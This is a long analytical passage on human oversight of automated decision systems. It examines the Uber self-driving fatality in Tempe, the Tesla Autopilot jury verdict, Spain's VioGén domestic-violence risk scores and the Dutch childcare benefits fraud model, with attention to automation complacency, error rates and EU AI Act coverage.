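On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee (the operator) in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and video of the operator, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to within fractions of a second.

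### The last six seconds

The table follows the software's classifications of the woman. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detected her; the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
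| 4.2 | 72 | Changed the classification to a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Predicted that this "vehicle" would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 | Changed the classification to a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Changed to an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
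| 1.2 | 70 | Changed to a bicycle directly in the car's path; recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

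Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached its maximum automatic braking before impact, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

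The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, towards the place where she had put her phone. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no such activity. She looked up about one second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after.

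### How far the car travelled in a reaction time

At 72 km/h, a car covers 20 metres every second. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was still in a bend, and the NTSB thinks that even an attentive driver might not have looked her way. It left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from where it hit her. Police tests showed that the car could brake there at about 9 metres per second squared. A driver with a reaction time of t seconds would therefore have needed

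20t + 20²/(2 × 9) ≈ 20t + 22 metres

to stop.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | 42 m | Stops 32 m before her |
| 2 seconds | 40 m | 62 m | Stops 12 m before her |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | 82 m | Hits her at about 44 km/h |

A driver who reacted within about 2.6 seconds could have stopped the car in time. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the whole braking time from the time left, without accounting for the car covering less ground each second as it slowed. By either calculation, an attentive driver had a fair chance of stopping in time, and the NTSB concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

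When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the woman and needed about 20 metres to stop, even with instant, full braking. The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from her.

### Watching a road and checking advice

Automation bias led doctors in the scan experiments to accept wrong advice, but they could see the advice. The tablet in the Uber car showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the software had just classified a woman as a vehicle. The operator could discover the error only by watching the road, and she had to watch it for the whole trip, although there was almost never anything to correct.

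The driver had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. That night, she looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during her first lap, and nothing happened. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, which is insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. It cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare.

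Rarity had a different effect on the baggage screeners described earlier, who still looked at every image but became less willing to report a target. Greater willingness to intervene would not help an overseer who has stopped looking, because that overseer never sees the evidence.

The operator was streaming a television show, which is more than a lapse in concentration, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. But other operators also broke this rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

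A person who looks up must also find the hazard, judge where it is heading, see what the car is already doing and choose between braking and steering before acting. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens only the time needed to reach the controls. Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned this operator that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. She may have felt no urgency then, but at the speed of the crash a car travels 60 metres in three seconds.

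### The safeguards Uber had removed

The car, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's software switched both off whenever it was driving, because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the standard car avoided a moving dummy or slowed down significantly.

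Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the television show.

A camera recorded the operator on every trip, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched her videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

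According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB has no power to assign legal liability.

### The verdict against Tesla

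Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance have much the same task as Uber's operator, but no training or supervisor. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Angulo was severely injured.

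McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025), and the claim against Tesla went to a jury in Miami. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Because most of the award is meant to punish the company, Tesla owes far more than the 33% might suggest.

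The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had driven badly but argued that Tesla's design had made the crash more likely. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three alleged defects:

- Autopilot switched off if the driver's hands left the wheel for too long, but the driver could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
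- It did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial in June 2025. According to Stempel (2025), she wrote that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that drivers might struggle to find the risks in the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

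Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that it had given extensive warnings. It also objected that the jury had heard about dissimilar accidents and about statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

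Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court, where it again blames McGee's recklessness. Florida's attorney general supports the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds liability, he wants the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages. That would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

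The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

Everyone agrees that McGee was not watching the road, but they disagree about whether his inattention relieves Tesla of responsibility or whether Tesla should have expected it and designed for it. The jury put most of the blame on McGee but rejected the idea that a carmaker can leave the whole task of catching errors to the driver.

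### Checking that the driver is watching

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had similar concerns about Autopilot. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* covers about two million Teslas and describes controls that may be insufficient to prevent crashes when drivers are not engaged. It lists 467 crashes, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths. These are counts of reports, so they do not show that inattention caused each crash or that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

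Checking a driver's hands does not show where the driver is looking. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also brought back the second person in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

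The Tempe timeline gives a rough idea of what such a camera could have achieved. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. An alarm set at three seconds would have sounded repeatedly before the pedestrian came into view. During the final look, it would have sounded about three seconds before the impact, with the car some 56 metres away. The car needed 22 metres to stop, so the operator would have had about 1.7 seconds to understand the situation and brake. That might have been enough, but the earlier alarms would have been more useful if they had made her put the phone away or prompted a supervisor to take her off the road. An eye-tracking camera still cannot establish whether a driver has understood what is ahead.

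According to the EDPS, telling drivers about a system's limits is also insufficient. It wants systems to include safeguards that stop them from operating beyond their intended function. Restricting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for would be one such safeguard. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Key Largo crash happened on a two-lane surface street, and that the same issue has recurred in fatal Autopilot crashes since 2016.

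### Cars under the AI Act

Both crashes happened in the United States. In the EU, a national authority must approve a new car model before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves cars largely to this system. It lists the type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products under that section from almost all of the Act's direct duties, even if they contain a high-risk AI system.

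The Act's requirements apply to cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers therefore have to follow those vehicle rules, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

Article 14 addresses risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the plaintiffs who sued Tesla over McGee's crash relied on much the same idea. A European driver gets that protection only as far as the vehicle rules provide it, while a claim for compensation after a crash would fall under product liability law.

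## Police risk scores for victims of domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer uses software called VioGén to estimate how likely he is to attack her again. The officer has hours to question the software's rating. If the rating is too low and nobody raises it, the woman may go home with little more than advice and a list of telephone numbers.

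Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the rules for the current version. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own tools, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation by Spanish lawyers, statisticians and mathematicians.

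### From the questionnaire to police protection

The officer fills in a form called the VPR. The version that Martínez Garay studied, in use from 2019, has 35 indicators covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. Under the ministry's guide, officers should let the woman describe events freely, find the answers in her account and compare it with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents. They mark each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known".

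A formula then turns the answers into a risk level, using weights for the indicators that the ministry keeps secret. The level reflects the risk of any new violence, including threats and breaches of a court order. In 2019, the ministry added a separate calculation, scale H, for very serious or lethal violence, after its developers found that only 13 of the 35 indicators had a statistically significant link with homicide. If scale H indicates a high risk, the software marks the case as one of "special relevance" and raises a rating in the bottom two levels to medium or high.

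Until 2025 the scale had five risk levels, from "not appreciated" (negligible) to extreme. The current rules have four. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it, and the measures are compulsory.

| Level | Main measures | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
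| Medium | Occasional random patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools; checks that the man is obeying court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random surveillance of the man; a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Under the instruction, the officer takes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. But officers can only raise the computed level, if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture; they cannot lower it. They must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station, and can redo it for up to 72 hours as they learn more.

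### How often officers keep the computed level

Critics usually cite the finding that officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. A 2024 New York Times investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributes a figure of about 95% to officials. If both figures come from the 2014 study, they are older than scale H and the current version.

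Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, also reports the 95% figure and concludes from it that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to its *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the ministry welcomed Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit but never acted on it. Eticas therefore examined the system from outside, using interviews with survivors and public data.

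The acceptance rate does not establish whether officers are missing risk levels that are too low. Suppose two police forces each assess 1,000 women, and officers in each force raise the system's risk level for 50 of them. In the first force, exactly 50 levels were too low, and officers raised all of them. In the second, 250 were too low, and officers raised 25 of those along with 25 that were already right. Both forces have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the first detected 100% of the levels that were too low and the second detected 10%.

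The ban on lowering a level also raises the acceptance rate. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it, and this counts as acceptance. According to Martínez Garay, the people who run VioGén knowingly accept many false alarms to miss fewer women in danger. If they have succeeded, relatively few levels will be too low, and even a sceptical officer would seldom have a reason to raise one.

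Officers also influence the result before they see it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every indicator requires a judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether he forced his partner to have sex. An officer who fears for the woman may answer "yes" in doubtful cases and get a higher risk level, while one who distrusts her may do the opposite. The acceptance rate would not reflect either case, because neither officer overrode the result.

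To measure over-reliance separately from accuracy, the ministry could ask a random sample of officers to record their own rating before seeing the computed one. If they often lowered their rating to match the computed one, they would be deferring to the software. The ministry could also give officers invented cases in which the computed level is "low" but the file contains a serious danger missing from the form. The share of officers who raised the level would be a detection rate, comparable to those in the experiments with doctors.

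The ministry could also use existing records. Among women whose computed level was "low", it could compare later violence against those whose level an officer raised with violence against the rest. If the first group suffered more despite extra protection, the officers probably knew something that the formula did not take into account. Outsiders do not have the data for such comparisons. Martínez Garay notes that Catalonia publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, its risk tool for prisoners, and suggests that the ministry do the same for VioGén.

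Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, suggests that officials might defer to software because anyone who contradicts it must justify the decision and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while anyone who follows it can blame the protocol. Bernstein and colleagues suggested a similar motive for radiologists whose AI results stayed on file. But one of Martínez Cristóbal's examples is an official who lowers an abuser's risk level, which police using VioGén cannot do. Fear of blame could even lead an officer to raise a level. Workload is more likely to deter officers from raising it, since every higher level commits the police to more surveillance.

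### Women killed after a low rating

In 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the Times's account of what followed. An officer answered the software's 35 questions, the software rated her risk "low", and the police accepted the rating. Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

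The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. According to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, those 98 killings took place between 2010 and 2022.

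A research poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues gives separate figures for 2007 to 2016, 2019 and 2020. In those years, partners or former partners killed 114 women who had previously reported violence. The poster gives risk levels for 97 of them: 46 negligible, 27 low, 19 medium, five high and none extreme. Eticas counted only 71 such killings between 2003 and 2021, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Its list must be incomplete, because the poster has 94 for 2007 to 2016 alone.

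Most of the women who survived had low ratings, so the fact that most of the women who died did too doesn't by itself show that the software fails. The Star reports that 83% of the 92,000 women with active cases were in the lower categories. The table shows the killing rates that Martínez Garay and colleagues give for 2013 to 2015, applied to 100,000 women. The split between risk levels is invented, except that 83% of the women are in the bottom two.

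| Level | Women | Share killed | Expected killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45,000 | 0.01% | 4.5 |
| Low | 38,000 | 0.02% | 7.6 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 0.05% | 7.5 |
| High | 2,000 | 0.32% | 6.4 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | **26.0** |

A woman rated high risk is 32 times as likely to be killed as one rated negligible risk, yet nearly half of the women killed were rated in the bottom two levels. This can happen even if the ratings rank the women correctly. Police protection may also have prevented some killings at the higher levels, in which case the real difference in danger is larger than the table shows.

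Women who receive a low rating may still be in danger. The Star cites ministry figures showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Police officers may not realise that a "low" rating can mean a risk of about one in seven.

A single death does not prove that a low rating was incorrect, but false or missing answers would make the rating unfounded. In Hemid's case, an investigator would have to compare the 35 answers with what she and others had told the police, and look for known dangers that the form left out. The investigator would then have to ask whether a higher level would have brought measures capable of stopping her husband. Occasional patrols leave a woman alone most of the time, so protection can fail even when the rating is higher. NDTV's *Police Algorithm Said Woman Faces 'Medium' Risk, She Was Killed Weeks Later*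 describes a woman named Lina who was rated at medium risk and died three weeks later, allegedly killed by her former partner.

### What the developers' studies measured

Martínez Garay reanalyses a 2016 study in which López-Ossorio and colleagues, some of whom worked for the ministry, followed 407 cases. Within three months, 20 of the women reported new violence. The software had rated 17 of them above negligible risk, a sensitivity of 85%. Of the 387 who reported no new violence, 208 had a negligible rating, a specificity of 53.7%.

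The 85% figure counts a "low" rating as a successful warning. Of the 196 women rated above negligible, 157 were rated "low", which now brings mostly advice and contact with the police. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 17 women received stronger protection. With only 20 new reports, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 62% to 97%. If a woman was attacked again but did not return to the police, the study counted her rating as correct if it was negligible and as a false alarm if it was higher.

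Lethal violence is harder to predict because it is much rarer. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that partners or former partners kill about 53 women a year in Spain, of whom only about 16 have previously reported violence. The developers put the sensitivity of scale H at about 80%, so it would flag at most 13 of the 16. In 2024, it was flagging about 11,000 cases, or roughly 846 for every killing it might predict.

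A score that justifies protecting a woman may not justify detaining the man. Police can respond to those 11,000 warnings with more patrols if they have the staff, but judges can also see the ratings when they decide on restraining orders or pre-trial detention. Detaining the man in every flagged case would mean jailing about 846 men to prevent one killing, which Martínez Garay and colleagues consider plainly disproportionate.

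The government credits VioGén with a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. Martínez Garay finds the government's claims of success consistent with the limited data available, but says it is hard to tell what would have happened without the system. Police training, new laws and changes in who reports violence could all have contributed to the fall.

### Women born outside Spain

Counting only reported violence could disadvantage some groups. According to Martínez Garay and colleagues, surveys show that women born abroad suffer more frequent and more serious partner violence than women born in Spain. Yet these women are especially over-represented at VioGén's lower risk levels and among inactive cases. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first complaint.

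They may suffer fewer attacks, or they may be less willing to return to the police. In the second case, the developers would be treating the lack of a new report as a sign of safety, much as the American health program described earlier treated low spending as a sign of good health. Martínez Garay and colleagues looked at killings, because counts of these do not depend on a woman's willingness to report. Between 2015 and 2021, 43 women born in Spain and 41 born abroad were killed after having reported violence. The rate per head of population was about five times as high for women born abroad.

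Most of that gap has little to do with VioGén. The rate of all killings, including those of women who had never gone to the police, was about 3.6 times as high for women born abroad. The rest of the gap arises because a larger share of foreign-born victims had made an earlier report (28.5% against 19.7%). To show that the software underrates the risk to foreign-born women, researchers would need to compare women with the same rating. The figures still cast doubt on the ministry's explanation, at least for the women in greatest danger.

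### The 2025 revision

In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The instruction containing the new rules took effect on 30 June 2025.

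The most visible change is the end of the "not appreciated" level. The instruction acknowledges that this label appeared not to match the attacks, some serious, that followed in some cases. Women who would have been rated "not appreciated" are now rated "low". But police reassess low-risk women without court measures within 90 days, the same interval as for the old level, so some women may notice little difference beyond the name. The instruction also brings together special procedures for men who abuse several women and adds a period of supervision before police close certain complex cases.

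All the error rates above come from earlier versions and may not hold for VioGén-2. Later statistics will also be hard to compare with the old ones, because merging two levels puts more women, and therefore more deaths, under the label "low".

### The duty to protect life and the AI Act

The right to life, in Article 2 of the EU Charter, can require a state to protect people from one another. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) that authorities violate the equivalent right in the European Convention if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and failed to take reasonable measures. In *Kurt v Austria* (2021), a domestic violence case, the court added that authorities must make their own comprehensive risk assessment and not rely only on the victim's view of the danger.

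A low VioGén rating would be a weak defence for police who knew of a serious threat. But a killing after a low rating does not automatically mean that the authorities violated the right to life, because that depends on what they could have known and reasonably done at the time.

Annex III, point 6(a), of the AI Act covers AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers VioGén likely to be high-risk for this reason. It adds that point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, may also apply if police protection counts as such assistance. The main danger here is that a woman goes without help, whereas most Annex III entries concern people whom a system might wrongly accuse, reject or exclude, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.

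All of this assumes that VioGén is an AI system. Martínez Garay thinks it is not, because she reads the definition in Article 3(1) as requiring the ability to adapt after deployment. According to the ministry's instruction, VioGén-2 does not use machine learning and its cut-off points do not change with use. However, the wording of Article 3(1) is only that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a formula is not excluded just because it is fixed.

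The harder condition is that the system must infer from its input how to generate an output. Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that carries out rules defined solely by people. VioGén's developers used statistics on past cases to choose and weight the indicators, so the rules came partly from data. Once installed, though, the software only applies a fixed formula to an officer's answers. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, also exclude some simple statistical methods from the definition of an AI system. VioGén could plausibly fall inside or outside that definition.

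If VioGén's existing formula falls outside the Act, the rules on human oversight do not apply to it, although a wrong rating is just as dangerous for the woman. A version based on machine learning would be much more clearly covered. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) tested one on VioGén data, and Martínez Garay reports that it predicted repeat violence better than the existing formula. Ministry staff told her team that it was only an experiment and that they had no plans to use it.

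## Welfare fraud flags in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, about 26,000 by a common estimate. It ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the affair violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. The risk classification model, software that scored benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors, had flagged some of these parents to officials. An official reviewed each application before changing or stopping the benefit. These officials did not face the time pressure that drivers and police officers do, but wrong decisions still stood for years.

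Dutch parents pay for childcare and the state covers part of the cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state's share ranges from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. The state pays its share in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of it.

### What the model scored

The Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes the model that the tax authority ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The model gave new applications and changes to existing ones a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but how many they reviewed depended on how many staff were free, so a parent's chance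 of being checked depended partly on staffing and on other people's scores.

The tax authority trained the model on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model gave weight to characteristics that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a low income, benefit debts or a long distance between home and nursery. Later training used new examples, including applications that the model had selected and others chosen at random. If an official had judged a correct application incorrect because the office had lost a document, the model could learn to treat similar parents as risky.

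One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says the indicator was included because a gang had recently brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and because staff had found that foreign nationals sometimes struggled with applications and made more mistakes. Those difficulties could equally have justified offering them help.

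The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found the use of the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). A foreign national's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which none of the indicators recorded. A lawful resident could therefore get a higher risk score because of her nationality, even if her application was perfect. Such a score was an incorrect output because it was unlawfully discriminatory, whether or not the application contained a mistake.

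The tax authority removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because nationality had lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals. Another indicator was also linked to nationality. The model used the age of a person's citizen service number to estimate how long they had been in the country, according to a later letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

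The same letter compares about 79,000 people whose applications officials reviewed between 2014 and 2019 with all benefit recipients. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those reviewed. The ministry says that nationality alone never led to a review, and that most of those selected would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different. Even if that is true, nationality could still determine whether an applicant near the cut-off was reviewed.

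### What the reviewing officials knew

The officials who reviewed the applications did not know the score or the reason for the selection. They checked each application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding the score may have helped by preventing it from swaying their judgment, but they still knew that the applications had been sent to them for extra checking.

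An official could find an application correct and release the payment but could not see that nationality had contributed to its selection. In hiring experiments, reviewers who saw discriminatory recommendations have passed them along. The Dutch officials had even less chance of noticing the discrimination, because it would have shown only in the model's weights or in a comparison of many applicants.

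Amnesty International calls the model a black box, meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs but not how it worked. This fits the officials who reviewed applications and the parents, but not the data specialists, because training produced a scorecard listing the points for each indicator. The tax authority later gave eight of these scorecards to the data protection authority, which could read the nationality indicator directly from them. The data specialists could have spotted the problem in the same way, but they did not review the applications.

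### One application, from score to court

A hypothetical single mother lives lawfully in the Netherlands but is not a Dutch national. Her childcare costs €20,000 a year, of which the state pays 96%, or €19,200. She should pay the other €800 but has so far paid only €500. In the autumn, she asks for more hours of childcare, and the model gives her application a high score.

The data specialists and their managers could have corrected the score by removing the nationality indicator. In 2013, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the tax authority's explanation, said the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the model for another five years. The Ministry of Finance acknowledges that evaluations covered the model's technical performance, the reviews and the revenue, but paid too little attention to its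 purpose and overall results. The tax authority approved a data protection assessment of the model only in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting it down. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to be done before a system is first used.

While the official reviews the mother's application, her existing payments continue but the increase has to wait. A new applicant would receive nothing during the review, sometimes for several months. The official writes to ask for proof of payment. The mother misunderstands the letter and sends only some of the documents, or she sends all of them and the office loses some. The ministry admits that the office lost documents.

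The law required officials to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of the tax authority's files, shows that they rarely did so. It includes 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and for which officials then stopped the benefit. In 88 of these cases, the parent's reply to the first letter was missing or incomplete, but officials sent a reminder in only six. In some procedures, the reminder letter itself stopped the benefit immediately. Officials phoned the parent or someone else, such as the childcare provider, in 15 of the 100 cases, though a call might have settled the mother's case in a few minutes.

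The official instead finds that she has not paid €300 of her contribution. If the tax authority reduced the benefit in proportion, she would owe €288 (96% of €300). Under the strict rule it applied until late 2019, it could reclaim the full €19,200. A family with a high income and the same childcare costs would have received, and had to repay, about €6,660, so the poorest families faced the largest demands for the same mistake.

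Amnesty International reports that parents whom officials had flagged as fraudsters received a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they had to repay more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether they had acted deliberately. Parents with this label had to repay the whole sum at once instead of in instalments.

She could object to the tax authority, which could still withdraw the demand. But Amnesty International reported that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often received no answer. In the sample of 100 stopped benefits, 30 parents objected or asked for a review, and 21 of them succeeded. The study does not show whether officials had made a mistake or parents had later supplied the missing documents. Parents with strong cases may also have been more likely to object. Still, the result suggests that the authority could have corrected many of these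 decisions much earlier.

A mother whose objection failed could go to court. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment, so an appeal in 2015 would probably have failed, however unfair the sum looked. The court then reversed its position and held that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

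### How the harm grew

The error harms the mother more at each stage. When the official first writes to her, she only needs to pay €300 or send in a receipt. A few weeks later, she owes €19,200 and has lost the benefit that allowed her to work. After some years without a payment plan, she may have lost her job and her home, and a refund cannot fully undo that. Amnesty International describes families who suffered debt, unemployment, eviction, mental illness and divorce.

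The error could also affect her later applications. Officials could mark a parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every new application or change to manual review. They did this in 91 of the 100 stopped childcare cases in the sample. The mark led to a new request for documents in only seven of those 91 cases, so it often had little visible effect. The tax authority could also use the original decision as an example of an incorrect application when it next trained the model.

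### Sandra Palmen's warning

In some cases, people inside the tax authority found the error, but the authority did not correct it. The best-known example is the eleventh case of a fraud team that the authority set up in 2013 to investigate childcare agencies. The case concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and visits to 16 childminders in November 2013 produced no evidence of fraud. In April 2014, the tax authority nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients, almost all of whom had dual nationality, as fraudsters.

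Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo in March 2017 that drew on a decision by the Council of State. She called the authority's conduct reprehensible and recommended that it compensate the parents. Officials circulated and discussed the memo that spring and again in June 2019, but nobody took responsibility for acting on it, and the authority continued to fight parents in court. The public learned of the memo only in October 2020.

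The formula for uncorrected outputs given earlier, N·e·(1 − d·r), also applies to errors made by people. Palmen's memo raised the detection rate d for this group of parents to 100%, but the share of detected errors corrected in time, r, stayed at zero, so every error remained. She could advise her superiors but could not withdraw a demand or pay compensation. Nobody accepted her advice, perhaps because doing so would have cost money and might have forced the authority to reopen similar cases.

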